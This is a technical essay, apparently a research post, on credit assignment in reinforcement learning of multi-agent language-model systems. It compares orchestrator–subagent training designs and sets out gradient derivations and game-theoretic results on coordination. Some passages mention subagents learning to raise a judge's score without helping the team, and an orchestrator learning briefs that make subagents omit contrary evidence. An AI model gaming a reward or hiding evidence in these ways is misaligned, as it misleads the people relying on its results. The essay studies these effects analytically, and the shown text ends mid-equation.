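Another language model judges the quality of the subtask. If its score runs from 0 to 1, a subagent that writes an excellent report in a failed episode gets 0.1 + 0 + 0.5 = 0.6, while one that writes a useless but well-formatted report in a successful episode gets 0.1 + 0.4 + 0 = 0.5. WideSeek-R1 would reverse this ranking, giving the useless report a positive advantage and the excellent one a negative advantage.

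Hong and colleagues consider the balance between the final answer and the judge's score crucial. If the final answer counts for too much, a subagent that did its job well may get a low reward because the main agent made a mistake. If the judge's score counts for too much, subagents may learn to raise that score in ways that don't help the team.

The number of subagent calls varies between episodes, which complicates processing in fixed-size batches. Hong and colleagues use eight episodes per question and adjust each to eight subagent calls, duplicating some at random if there are too few and dropping some if there are too many. The software compares each call's reward with the average over all 64 calls, which excludes the main agent's rewards.

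Hong and colleagues tested whether updating the subagent helps. They first trained the models on simple problems, then moved to harder ones and froze the subagent in one version. Training both models gave consistently better results on three benchmarks, including GAIA, than training only the main agent, and a single agent earned the lowest rewards in training. The experiment supports updating subagents, but not necessarily shared credit, because half of the subagent's reward came from a judgment of its own work.

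### The designs compared

| Design | What training updates | Shared weights in training? | What the reward covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Swarm, *Kimi K2.5* | Orchestrator only | No; subagents run on fixed checkpoints | Task result, plus temporary bonuses for starting subagents and finishing subtasks |
| PARSER, Li and colleagues | Lead agent only | No; subagents run on a fixed off-the-shelf model | Match between the final answer and the correct one |
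| E³-Orch, Liu and colleagues | Orchestrator only | No; subagents are a fixed pool of agents | Task success, cost and well-formed plans, credited to individual decisions |
| WideSeek-R1, Xu and colleagues | Lead agent and all subagents | Yes | Mainly the final answer, with one advantage for every context |
| M-GRPO, Hong and colleagues | Main agent and subagent | No; two models with the same starting point | Main agent: format and final answer. Subagent: format, final answer and quality of its subtask |
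| Codex and Claude Code, Zhang | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

OpenAI and Anthropic publish much more about how their products run than about how they train them to coordinate. *AutoSwarm* (2026) tests Codex in its "ultra" mode, which has built-in subagent orchestration. Liu and colleagues list Claude Code's agent teams and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra among the advanced systems that coordinate agents adaptively. Claude Code has built-in subagents for jobs such as exploring code and planning, and lets users define their own. Zhang also cites an Anthropic project in which sixteen copies of Claude worked in parallel on a C compiler of about 100,000 lines, over roughly 2,000 sessions.

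These facts are consistent with every design in the table, and also with no multi-agent training at all, since a capable model may coordinate well from instructions alone. Noam Brown's remarks suggest that OpenAI probably does some multi-agent training, but they don't show which of these designs it resembles.

The answer matters for both claims about shared rewards. In Agent Swarm, shared credit doesn't shape the subagents directly. A subagent that writes a helpful note may raise the score, but training doesn't make such notes more likely, except by teaching the orchestrator to ask for them. For training purposes, K2.5's swarm, the best-known one, is a single learner that uses subagents as tools, so it isn't a full case of the problem. WideSeek-R1 is a full case, though with a much smaller model. M-GRPO falls in between, since the team's result makes up at most 40% of a subagent's reward.

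### Can orchestrator training still reach the subagents?

Subagents with frozen weights can still change their behaviour, because the orchestrator writes their instructions. If the bridge orchestrator learns to add "distinguish the opening to traffic from the official ceremony" to each brief, the local-history subagent may start to report both dates, even though its policy has not changed. In the example of the grader with a faulty reference work, the orchestrator could learn to write briefs that lead subagents to omit contrary evidence. An observer could then trace the omissions to the orchestrator's instructions, so they would be weaker evidence of a goal that belongs only to the whole set.

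Training can also change subagents through shared weights. Subagents that run on an old checkpoint during training may run on newer weights afterwards. *Kimi K2.5* describes the subagents in its tests as "K2.5-based" but doesn't specify the checkpoint. If they ran on the same final weights as the orchestrator, training on the orchestrator's tokens had changed their policy too.

A standard approximation shows how this could happen. Let *a* be an output of the orchestrator after history *g*, and *b* a possible output of a subagent after history *h*. A small update on *a*, with advantage *A* and step size η, changes the log-probability of *b* by roughly

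η · *A* · [∇ log π(*a* | *g*) · ∇ log π(*b* | *h*)]

Each ∇ term is the direction to move the weights to make that output more likely. If the two directions are similar, the product in brackets is positive, and rewarding the orchestrator for *a* also makes *b* more likely. If they are opposed, *b* becomes less likely, and if they are at right angles, the update has almost no effect on *b*. For example, training an orchestrator to write precise instructions might also make subagents' reports more precise. The insecure-code experiment, in which narrow training changed GPT-4o's answers to unrelated questions, shows that such side effects can be large.

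This differs from shared credit because the scores reflect what the old subagents did. If orchestrator training happens to make the new subagents careless, no score in that training run will have penalised them for it. Developers can partly correct for this by installing the newer weights in the subagents, training the orchestrator again and discarding versions that do badly. The team's results would then affect which subagents are kept, but only through a choice among whole versions of the model, which is much coarser than an update on each subagent's tokens.

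PARSER would be convenient for measuring the side effect. Its smaller lead agent starts from Qwen3.5-4B, the same model that runs the subagents, and training changes only the lead agent's copy. Researchers could keep the trained lead agent and compare subagents running on the original weights with subagents running on the lead agent's new weights. Any difference in their reports on the same queries and passages would have to come from training on the lead agent's tokens, since no subagent's output was part of the update.

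## What does a shared reward reinforce in each context?

When subagents aren't frozen, one score can update every context, as in WideSeek-R1. Although this score doesn't rate each report separately, a subagent can still learn something useful from it on average, but the effect may only become clear over a great many episodes.

*General learned delegation by clones* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the derivation for SELFCEST, a system in which an orchestrator starts clones of itself by calling a tool. Each clone works on a subtask in its own context and returns a short result. All the contexts run on the same weights, which training updates using one reward for the episode.

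### The gradient of a whole episode

An episode is a long series of token choices spread over several contexts. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of those choices, so its log-probability is a sum:

log *p*(episode) = Σᵢ Σₜ log π(*a*ᵢₜ | *h*ᵢₜ) + *c*

Here *a*ᵢₜ is the *t*-th token generated in context *i*, and *h*ᵢₜ is the history before it. The term *c* covers search results and other events whose probabilities, given the model's outputs, don't depend on the weights. Each token appears in the sum once, under the context that generated it, so a subagent's tokens aren't counted again when its report becomes part of the orchestrator's history.

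Training tries to increase the expected reward *J*, which is the reward of every possible episode weighted by its probability. A change in the weights changes those probabilities but not the reward of any given episode. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

∇*J* = E[*R* · ∇ log *p*(episode)] = E[Σᵢ *R* · Σₜ ∇ log π(*a*ᵢₜ | *h*ᵢₜ)]

where E is the average over episodes. For each context, the software takes the direction that would make its output more likely, multiplies it by the episode's reward and adds up the results. *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (2026) gets the same result from a general theorem about teams of learners: with shared weights, the gradient for the team equals the sum of the gradients for its members. If the contexts run on separate weights, each model gets only its own contexts'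 part of the sum.

The formula would look the same for one long context. In the derivation for SELFCEST, a scheduler selects the active context, and starting a clone is a sequence of tokens like any other, so the whole episode is a single decision process. A plan that helps later in the same context enters the gradient in the same way as a report that helps a different context.

The contexts still differ in what they can respond to, because each term depends only on its own context's history. The local-history subagent can't adjust its report to the newspaper's date, even if that would increase the reward. Training can only find habits that work well on average, given each context's history.

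We can also work out what the gradient favours in a single context. For an output *a* after a history *h*, the average push is proportional to

E[*R* | *h*, *a*] − E[*R* | *h*]

This is the average reward of episodes in which the context outputs *a*, minus the average over everything it might output at that point. A shared reward therefore reinforces whatever raises the episode's score, given how the other contexts currently behave. That need not be the best report on its own terms. If the bridge orchestrator often gets confused by long reports, training will favour short ones, even if they leave out the difference between the opening and the ceremony. (In practice, GRPO also divides by the standard deviation and limits the size of each update, so it follows this gradient only approximately.)

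### Teammates and rival attempts

GRPO also compares episodes with each other. Every context in an episode gets the same advantage, so the newspaper subagents in two episodes may get advantages of opposite sign even though they do the same job.

A success in one episode also lowers the advantage of the others, because it raises the group's average. The episodes compete only in this calculation, since no context can read or affect another episode, and all the episodes update the same weights.

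### Subagents that are right 80% of the time

Suppose each subagent is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, and the orchestrator always handles the reports correctly. If the answer depends on two subagents both being right, the system succeeds 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time. When a subagent is right, its partner is also right 80% of the time, so the average reward is 0.8, which is 0.16 above the mean. When it is wrong, the episode always fails, so the reward is 0, which is 0.64 below the mean.

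If the answer needs all ten subagents to be right, the system succeeds only 10.7% of the time. When one subagent is right, the episode still fails about 87% of the time because at least one of the other nine is wrong, and each failure makes the subagent's good report less likely. The good report is still reinforced slightly on average, because each rare success raises its probability by more than each failure lowers it.

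If two subagents are each right 80% of the time, independently, and the shared reward is 1 when either is right and 0 otherwise, an episode with one wrong subagent still succeeds 80% of the time. Subtracting the average reward of 0.96 gives the wrong subagent +0.04 when the episode succeeds and −0.96 when both subagents fail, which averages −0.16.

| What the answer needs | Mean score | Right subagent, relative to the mean | Wrong subagent, relative to the mean | Groups of eight attempts with identical scores |
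|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both of two subagents | 0.64 | +0.16 | −0.64 | 3% |
| All ten subagents | 0.107 | +0.027 | −0.107 | 40% |
| Either of two subagents | 0.96 | +0.04 | −0.16 | 72% |

Training pushes in the right direction in every row, but the push can be weak compared with the noise. Telling right reports from wrong ones equally reliably takes roughly fifteen times as many episodes with ten subagents as with two. Under GRPO, a group also contributes nothing when all eight attempts get the same score. This happens in 40% of groups when the answer needs ten subagents, because all eight attempts fail, and in 72% when either of two is enough, because all eight succeed. Real copies of one model probably make many of the same mistakes, so the independence assumed here is generous.

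Zhang calls this weakening of the signal "credit diffusion". *Agent-Temporal Credit Assignment for Optimal Policy Preservation in Sparse Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the practical effect as high variance in the estimated advantages, which slows learning.

### Scoring a context against what would have happened otherwise

A *difference reward* is the team's reward minus the reward the team would have received without a particular agent. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces the idea to work by Wolpert and Tumer in 2001. In symbols,

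*D*ᵢ = *R* − *R*₋ᵢ

Suppose again that the task succeeds if either of two subagents is right. If both are right, each gets a difference reward of 0, because the other would have succeeded alone. If only one is right, it gets 1 and the other gets 0. On average, a subagent gets 0.2 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong. This gap of 0.2 is the same as under the shared reward, where the averages were +0.04 and −0.16, but a wrong report no longer gets credit when the other subagent is right.

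The gap stays the same because subtracting any baseline from the reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged, as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the output being scored. *R*₋ᵢ meets this condition if the episode without the agent uses nothing from that output.

Difference rewards help less when the answer needs all ten subagents. Removing any one of them causes failure, so *R*₋ᵢ is zero and the difference reward equals the episode's score. A *counterfactual baseline* works better here. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017) introduced one such method, COMA, which keeps the other agents' actions fixed and averages over what this agent might have done. If another subagent is wrong, the episode fails whatever this one reports, so its advantage is zero instead of negative. If the nine others are right, a right report gets 1 − 0.8 = +0.2 and a wrong one gets −0.8. On average,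 a right report gets +0.027 and a wrong one −0.107, as in the table, but with much less noise.

Finding out what would have happened is difficult. COMA trains a second model, a critic, to predict it. This improved both training speed and results in StarCraft unit combat. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (Castellini, Devlin and Oliehoek, 2020) avoids that critic by computing the difference directly from the reward function, or from a learned model of it if the function is unknown. With language models, software can also rerun part of the episode.

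Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, assign counterfactual credit in a system with two roles, a Thinker that reasons about a mathematics problem and a Solver that reads the reasoning and answers. They score the Thinker by having the Solver answer alone and subtracting that result from the joint result. They can't test the Solver the same way because removing it would leave no answer, and the bridge orchestrator would pose the same problem.

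With GRPO, all four models tested scored 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points higher on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, when trained with counterfactual credit rather than a shared reward. On AMC23, a smaller set, counterfactual credit raised one model's score from 20% to 35% and lowered another's from 57.5% to 45%. The counterfactual runs also used more compute, so the two methods were not compared on equal terms.

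Deleting the local-history subagent's context would leave the bridge orchestrator with two matching dates and no conflict to resolve. The comparison would then measure the value of having a third subagent, but training requires a comparison between this subagent's report and others it might have written. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows that deletion shifts the credit for all those possible reports by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same, but comparisons between different subagents become unreliable.

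The C3 method replaces a message instead. It samples alternatives from the same history and reruns the rest of the episode with each one. E³-Orch does much the same for the orchestrator's decisions, but C3 covers every agent's messages. The credit for a message is its average result minus the average for the other alternatives. The credit is exact, apart from sampling error, if the saved record contains everything that affects the rest of the episode. A subagent that searches the live web may break this condition, because a page can change between the original run and the rerun.

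In a two-agent system, C3 ranked alternative messages using four reruns of each. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.69 with a reference based on 16 reruns, close to the 0.73 correlation between two such references. A learned critic reached only 0.29. Over five training runs, C3 also beat MAGRPO by 8.28 points on MATH500. MAGRPO gives every decision in an episode the same score. These results are better evidence for assigning credit precisely than the mixed results with the Thinker and Solver, although they also come from a team of two.

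Reruns take more compute as teams grow. A limit of eight reruns per question is too low to try two alternatives for each message in a five-message episode. Of the 84 works in Zhang's survey, only C3 explicitly estimates counterfactual credit for single messages. In *COLLATOR*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) reduce the work by training only the orchestrator. They change one entry in its plan, such as a link that passes one agent's output to another, run the changed plan, and apply the difference in reward only to that entry's tokens.

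### What happened without a filter in SELFCEST

An exact difference reward would have taken too much compute for SELFCEST, because removing a clone means rerunning everything the orchestrator did after the clone returned. Li and colleagues instead used a rough substitute, a filter that multiplies each clone's advantage by a number between 0 and 1. They trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on arithmetic problems with up to ten operations on large integers.

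The first training runs used no filter and gave every clone the full advantage. In five of eight runs, the model stayed worse than before training and lost much of its existing ability to call tools. The other three runs were unstable, with sudden drops in reward.

They also compared three filters, with four runs for each:

| Filter | Weight on a clone's advantage | Best final accuracy in four runs |
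|---|---|---|
| Format | 1 if the software can read a final answer in the clone's output, otherwise 0 | 0.86 |
| Graded quality | Lower for a missing answer marker, an unfinished run or a truncated answer | 0.73 |
| Use | 1 if the clone's result appears in the orchestrator's final reasoning, otherwise 0 | 0.40 |

The filter based on use comes closest to measuring a clone's contribution, yet it did worst, scoring 0.40, well below the untrained model's 0.68 on arithmetic. The orchestrator sometimes produced the same text as a clone by coincidence, so the filter credited clones that hadn't helped. Each filter's score is the best of four runs, so the scores don't show how reliable the filters are, but luck alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 0.86 and 0.40.

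According to the derivation, training without a filter follows the correct gradient on average. The filter introduces a bias because its weight depends on the clone's own output. It blocks updates for malformed outputs in failed episodes as well as successful ones, so it removes punishment along with reward. The biased method worked and the unbiased one failed, which suggests that noise was the main problem. SELFCEST sampled only four attempts per question, which may be too few for the reward malformed outputs get in successful episodes to cancel against the punishment they get in failed ones. The software also averaged the loss over all tokens, so a clone whose output ran to the length limit had more influence than one with a short, clean answer.

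Ordinary misplaced blame did much less damage. In one episode, the orchestrator used eight clones to calculate the three main terms of a long expression, and a last clone added them up incorrectly. All the clones got a negative advantage, including those that had calculated correctly. But the other three attempts at the problem had succeeded with nearly the same subtasks, and Li and colleagues think the positive updates from those attempts partly offset the damage.

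The full system learned to delegate efficiently. After training on a mixture of mathematics problems, it improved from 0.68 to 0.83 on arithmetic. On problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, it matched the base model's reported accuracy of 0.47 with less than half the tokens. The reward also penalized long outputs, so shared credit alone doesn't explain the lower token use.

### One policy for all roles, or several

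Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, gave every role the episode's score and compared a single policy for all roles with a separate policy for each type of role. They tested three arrangements on mathematics and coding problems:

- Three models answer independently, and an aggregator chooses or combines their answers.
- An orchestrator writes a plan, three workers propose solutions, and a final role writes the answer.
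- A generator answers, and an evaluator can send the answer back for another attempt.

Separate policies learned faster in nearly every comparison and usually reached a higher peak. In the voting arrangement, for example, a 1.7-billion-parameter model peaked at 50.9% on mathematics with separate policies and 46.5% with a shared one. Each combination was trained only once and no model had more than 4 billion parameters, so small differences are weak evidence.

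Much of the gap came from how the software weighted outputs of different lengths. It averaged the loss over each output's own tokens, so a token in a 100-token verdict counted 50 times as much as one in a 5,000-token solution. On mathematics, the role that made the final decision wrote much shorter outputs than the others and accounted for well over its share of the shared gradient, while the roles that solved the problems learned slowly. When Zeng and colleagues gave longer outputs more weight in one voting system, the shared policy learned almost as fast as the separate ones and reached about the same peak. WideSeek-R1 also averages within each context, so it may have a similar imbalance if its plans and reports differ greatly in length.

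Several of the separate policies got worse after their peak, especially those for roles with multiple copies working in parallel. Such a policy received one update per copy at each training step. Merging these into a single update kept learning just as fast and delayed the decline.

In a further test, Zeng and colleagues scored each voter on its own answer, which removes the credit assignment problem for that role. The voters still ended up worse than a model trained alone. The shared score widened this gap late in training but didn't create it, so better credit assignment would not have eliminated it.

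A model trained alone and then placed in every role matched or beat the jointly trained voting and orchestrator arrangements. Joint training did better only for the generator and evaluator with separate policies. Using only a shared score, the evaluator learned to send back unfinished answers and the generator learned to complete them on the next turn, so each habit depended on the other. At 1.7 billion parameters, the pair reached 57.6% on mathematics, against 49.9% for one answer from a model trained alone. At the two larger sizes, allowing the single model a longer answer closed most of the pair's lead.

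Su and Wu (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?*, give a theoretical reason why separate policies sometimes help. If subtasks are independent, the hardest one determines how many training examples the team needs, but if they depend on one another, their difficulties add up. However, their analysis assumes that the reward splits into a part for each subtask, which a single score for the final answer doesn't provide.

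### Are "lazy agents" shirking?

Joint training can leave one role doing almost all the work. Zhang, Li and colleagues studied this in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025), using ReMA, a system in which a planning role and a reasoning role take turns on a mathematics problem. Both roles run on the same weights, and every turn in an episode gets the same advantage. After training, the reasoning role often gave blank responses or just repeated the plan.

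Zhang and colleagues measured a turn's influence by blocking the model's access to it and checking how much the model's predictions for the next turn changed. The reasoning role's influence rose slightly at first and then fell almost to zero, making it what researchers call a *lazy agent*. Accuracy on MATH500 fell from 75.0% before training to 74.4% after it.

A person on a team can gain by shirking, because they save their own effort while their colleagues share the loss. The two roles in ReMA have no such incentive, because they receive the same score and neither is penalised individually for writing more. SELFCEST does penalise long outputs, but it subtracts the penalty from the reward of the whole episode, so training favours a shorter output only when this benefits the episode as a whole. A context would have an incentive to shirk only if designers gave it a reward or penalty of its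 own, such as a token penalty applied to that context alone.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the laziness partly to the training formula, which divides each turn's contribution by the number of turns in the episode. Like WideSeek-R1's averaging over contexts, this reinforces the choices in a short successful episode more strongly than those in a long one. Early in training, episodes with blank or trivial replies tended to be shorter, so the formula favored those replies.

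They add that the short episode also fares better when both fail, but their formula seems to imply the opposite, since the short episode's turns would then get the larger penalty. If so, the bias favours trivial replies only when the episodes containing them score above the group's average, which is most likely on problems the planning role can solve by itself.

Removing the division helped but didn't solve the problem. Redundancy may explain part of the remaining problem. Once the planning role does the whole calculation, the reasoning role's output no longer affects the score, and its average update is zero. It still gets positive updates in successful episodes and negative ones in failed episodes, but these don't reflect how well it did, so its replies can drift and stop being useful.

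A theorem in the Thinker and Solver study shows that shared rewards and counterfactual credit give the same expected gradient, provided the counterfactual doesn't depend on the agent's output. So although the study describes shared rewards as encouraging "free-riding" and counterfactual credit as discouraging it, the shared reward contains no incentive to be redundant. Counterfactual credit makes learning less noisy by removing the accidental reward for a redundant agent.

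Prompting and a new training method both made the reasoning role more active. Instructions against trivial replies raised ReMA's accuracy on MATH500 from 74.4% to 75.6%. The training method removed the division by turns, added a bonus based on each turn's measured influence, and let the reasoning role discard its earlier work and start again. It reached 78.6% on MATH500. On AMC23, the full method scored 62.5%, but only 55.0% with the division by turns restored and 52.5% without the influence bonus.

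However, a role having little influence isn't always a problem. In some Thinker and Solver pairings, the Solver did better on MATH500 alone than with the Thinker, so a shared reward that made such a Thinker contribute less would improve the team.

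## Does a shared reward select for cooperation between contexts?

A shared reward gives no context an incentive to shirk, but training on it doesn't necessarily make contexts cooperate. Whether it does depends partly on what "cooperation" means.

*Coordination* means choosing actions that fit together. Two subagents coordinate when one searches the newspaper archive and the other searches the engineering firm's records, so neither repeats the other's work. *Altruism* means accepting a loss to benefit someone else, as when a person stays late to finish a colleague's work. *Team reasoning* means working out which combination of actions would be best for the group and then doing one's part in it. The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed theories of team reasoning, partly to explain choices that seem obvious but are hard to justify with ordinary game theory.

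The standard example is a game called Hi-Lo. In a version with two subagents, the orchestrator can compare their reports only if they have the same format. If both give exact dates, the system always answers correctly. If both give only years, it answers correctly 60% of the time, and if the formats differ, it always fails. A subagent that looks for its best reply to the other concludes that it should match the other's format, but this doesn't tell it which format to choose. A team reasoner asks what "we" should do, finds that two exact dates are best, and gives an exact date.

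### Altruism needs something to give up

When several decision-makers always receive the same payoff, they are in a *common-interest game*. Contexts whose only reward is one shared score are in this position, so none of them can give up reward to benefit another, as altruism would require. For example, a subagent that writes a long clarifying note has no separate score to lose.

Economists have studied this situation since the 1950s in the *theory of teams*, which Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed. In *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, Radner (2018) defines a team as several decision-makers who have common interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may have different information. Economists use the theory to work out who should decide what, who should have which information, and what rule each member should follow. The economist Groves points out that a standard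 team problem contains no incentive problem, because the members have no conflict of interest. Groves was interested in organisations whose employees have their own objectives.

Contexts can also have objectives of their own, which usually come from their instructions. Suppose the orchestrator tells the local-history subagent to finish within three searches. The subagent finds 1932 on its third search, suspects that this was the year of the ceremony, and makes a fourth search to check. It has given up part of its instructed objective for the benefit of the team, but it has given up nothing in terms of the reward. If such extra searches raise the score, training will make them more common, and the subagent will follow the search limit less reliably. This would happen because the searches helped produce right answers, though an observer who had read only the instructions might call it altruism.

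### Two subagents and two sources

Subagents can fail to coordinate even when they have no conflict of interest. Suppose a question needs evidence from two sources, and the orchestrator starts two subagents with exactly the same instructions. Each can search only one source, and they can't communicate. The episode scores 1 if they cover both sources and 0 otherwise.

The subagents have the same weights and the same history, so each picks the first source with the same probability, *q*. They cover both sources if one picks the first and the other picks the second, which can happen in two ways:

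P(both sources) = *q*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*)*q* = 2*q*(1 − *q*)

The probability of success is highest at *q* = 1/2, where it equals 1/2, so no shared policy can do better than choosing a source by coin toss. A policy that always picks the same source scores 0. If the orchestrator had assigned a different source to each subagent, they could have succeeded every time.

Adding randomness to the histories doesn't help by itself. If the software gives each subagent its own random number, neither subagent knows the other's number, so their choices remain independent and the limit of 1/2 still holds. But if the software labels one subagent "1" and the other "2", the labels are guaranteed to differ, so the policy can learn to send subagent 1 to the first source and subagent 2 to the second. In team theory terms, the designer has changed the team's information but not its incentives.

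Separate weights can also solve the problem, provided each model always fills the same place in the team. If the subagents pick the first source with probabilities *q*₁ and *q*₂, they succeed with probability *q*₁(1 − *q*₂) + (1 − *q*₁)*q*₂. Suppose *q*₂ drifts down to 0.49. The first model then does slightly better by picking the first source, so training raises *q*₁. This makes picking the second source more rewarding for the second model. The two models end up specialising without being assigned different jobs.

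| Arrangement | Best chance of covering both sources |
|---|---|
| Shared weights, same history, fixed choice | 0 |
| Shared weights, same history, random choice | 1/2 |
| Shared weights, each history with its own random number | 1/2 |
| Shared weights, histories labelled "1" and "2" | 1 |
| Separate weights, same history | 1 |

An orchestrator can learn to give its subagents different briefs, because episodes with different briefs score better. But this only works if the subagents follow their briefs. If they picked sources at random whatever the brief said, different briefs would score no better than identical ones. Likewise, if the orchestrator wrote its briefs at random, subagents would gain nothing by following them. A language model can usually follow instructions before this kind of training starts, so better briefs raise the score from the beginning.

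Hi-Lo shows another way for coordination to go wrong. Suppose each subagent initially gives an exact date 30% of the time and only a year otherwise. An exact date succeeds when the other subagent also gives one, which happens 30% of the time. Two years succeed 60% of the time, so giving a year succeeds 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of the time. Training therefore makes exact dates rarer, until both subagents give only years. Episodes with two exact dates succeed, but they make up only 9% of episodes, while 42% fail because just one subagent gave an exact date. For training to settle on exact dates, subagents would have to start out giving them more than 37.5% of the time.

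A shared reward selects for conventions that work with what the other contexts already do, and these may not be the best conventions. A team reasoner would give exact dates from any starting point. Training might still produce team reasoning if the tasks varied a lot, because a fixed habit of giving exact dates doesn't help a subagent choose between two programming interfaces. But the reward depends only on what the contexts output, so a subagent that gives exact dates out of habit gets the same advantage as one that has worked out the best joint plan. A subagent whose history doesn't mention the other subagent can hardly work out a joint plan.

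### What a shared policy can reach

A general theorem covers both examples. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) describes two self-driving taxis and two groups of people, one that needs to go home and one that needs to go to work. The payoff is 1 if both taxis drive to the same place and 2 if they split up. If the taxis are identical and follow the same strategy, the best they can do is each toss a coin, for an average of 1.5. This is the two-source problem with different payoffs.

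A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only its own. Marschak and Radner noted that a team's best set of strategies must be a Nash equilibrium, since any improvement by one member would improve the team's result. But training rarely finds the best strategies. It makes small changes and may stop at a *local optimum*, which no small change can improve. Emmons and colleagues prove that when the players are interchangeable and share one strategy, every local optimum of that strategy is a Nash equilibrium, so no single player could improve the result by deviating, even by a large amount.

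The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the shared strategy is a local optimum, but one player could gain by switching to some action. If every player instead switches to that action with a tiny probability, then when anyone switches, it is almost always exactly one player, which improves the reward on average. Cases in which two or more switch at once are too rare to cancel the gain. This small change therefore improves the shared strategy, so it wasn't a local optimum.

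In the two-source example, suppose *q* is 0.3, so the subagents succeed 42% of the time. If just one of them always picked the first source, they would succeed 70% of the time, a gain of 28 percentage points. If each subagent instead does this with a probability of 1% and otherwise chooses as before, exactly one switches in about 2% of episodes, and both switch in only 0.01%. The success rate rises to about 42.55%, so 0.3 wasn't a local optimum. At *q* = 0.5, a subagent that switches alone gains nothing.

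If developers must choose one strategy before knowing which player will be in which situation, the choice is symmetric even when the players end up with different jobs. Emmons and colleagues compare this to John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", where people choose the rules of their society without knowing their place in it. They expect such symmetry to be common when AI systems run on the same learned parameters. A policy shared by an orchestrator and its subagents fits this description fairly well, since it is a single plan that covers every history a context might have.

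The theorem covers only changes by one player at a time. Suppose both subagents toss coins, and the first changes its probability to 0.6 while the second changes to 0.4. They now succeed 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. If only the first had changed, they would still have succeeded 50% of the time. So, according to the theorem, developers who have trained one shared policy to a local optimum can't improve it by training a single copy further. They would have to change at least two copies.

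A second theorem shows that, certain ties aside, small joint changes can help if the shared strategy involves random choice but not if every player's action is fixed. Tossing coins over two sources is therefore unstable, while giving only years in Hi-Lo is stable. The subagents in Hi-Lo could still improve from 60% to 100%, but only if both made a large change at once.

A shared policy sometimes does best by not dividing the work. In another example by Emmons and colleagues, ten robots earn 1 if they all take action *a*, and slightly more than 1 if exactly one takes *b* and the other nine take *c*. Any other combination earns 0. With a shared strategy, the best way to get one *b* and nine *c*s is for each robot to choose *b* with a probability of 10%, which works only 39% of the time. Dividing the work would have to earn about 2.6 times as much as all taking *a* to be worth attempting with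 a shared strategy. For subagents with identical briefs, the equivalent of all taking *a* might be for all of them to search the most obvious source.

Emmons and colleagues measured how common unstable solutions are by generating small games with two to five players and two to five actions. When they drew the payoffs at random, the best shared strategy they found was unstable in 36% to 60% of the games, depending on the size of the game. In games where the best payoffs required everyone to choose the same action, the best shared strategy they found was always stable. For subagents, settling on a common format is the stable kind of game, but dividing up a search is more like the taxi problem.

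These results apply to players who can shift a tiny amount of probability to any action without changing anything else. A neural network may not be able to do this, because an update for one history also affects others. Training may also stop before it reaches a local optimum. The theorem assumes that the players' payoffs are exactly equal, but it still holds approximately if they differ slightly, for example if each context has a small bonus of its own.

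### One forgetful agent or several identical ones?

The same mathematics describes a single decision-maker with a bad memory. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) gives a well-known example in which a man plans his drive home from a bar. The first exit leads to a dangerous area (payoff 0), the second leads home (payoff 4), and if he misses both, he spends the night in a motel (payoff 1). The exits look the same, and when he reaches one, he can't remember whether he has already passed another.

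A fixed rule can't get him home, because he will do the same thing at both exits. Always exiting earns 0 and never exiting earns 1. If he exits with probability *p* each time, he expects

4*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)²

which is largest at *p* = 1/3, where it equals 4/3. Like the subagents with identical briefs, the driver does best by choosing at random, and a label on each exit would let him get home every time.

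Piccione and Rubinstein describe an alternative reading of such problems, which John Isbell proposed in 1957, in which the decision-maker is an organisation of many agents who have the same interests and act on different occasions. The organisation "forgets" because its agents can't communicate well or because it has to keep their instructions simple. Parallel subagents fit this reading closely, although they act at the same time, while the driver reaches his exits one after the other. The same equations describe one agent that can't tell which occasion it is facing and a team of identical agents that each face one occasion, so game theory doesn't settle whether an episode has one agent or several.

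The two readings can lead to different reasoning at the exit. Suppose the driver has decided never to exit. When he reaches an exit, he thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second, so exiting now would earn 2 on average, and he is tempted to change his plan. Letting him choose at random doesn't solve the problem. If he assumes that any rule he adopts now will also apply at a later exit, the only plan he won't want to revise is to exit with probability 5/9. This plan earns only about 1.19 on average when he evaluates it from the bar.

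Suppose instead that he treats himself at the other exit as a "twin-self" who will follow the original plan whatever he does now. If that plan is to exit with probability 1/3, he believes there is a 60% chance he is at the first exit. Exiting and continuing then both earn 8/5 on average, so he has no reason to change. The best plan is stable when each occasion has its own decision-maker and the others' behaviour is fixed. Emmons and colleagues regard this as perhaps the closest earlier result to their theorem.

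Piccione and Rubinstein see a real conflict between the two ways of reasoning and don't claim to have resolved it. Aumann, Hart and Perry reply in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that the considerations at the bar and at the exit do differ, but that there is no paradox or inconsistency. The dispute matters less for training, because a shared reward scores whole trips and adjusts the one policy that all the contexts follow. Training therefore searches for the plan that looks best from the bar. The driver's dilemma would arise only if a context worked out, during an episode, what its copies were likely to do.

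### Selection between groups and within them

The claim that shared credit "selects" for cooperation borrows an idea from evolutionary biology. Biologists have long debated how a trait that helps a group can spread if it puts the individuals who have it at a disadvantage within the group. George Price's equation, from the early 1970s, separates the two effects. For groups of equal size and a trait that offspring inherit exactly, it can be written as

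*w̄* · Δ*z̄* = Cov(*W*ₖ, *Z*ₖ) + E[Covₖ(*w*ᵢₖ, *z*ᵢₖ)]

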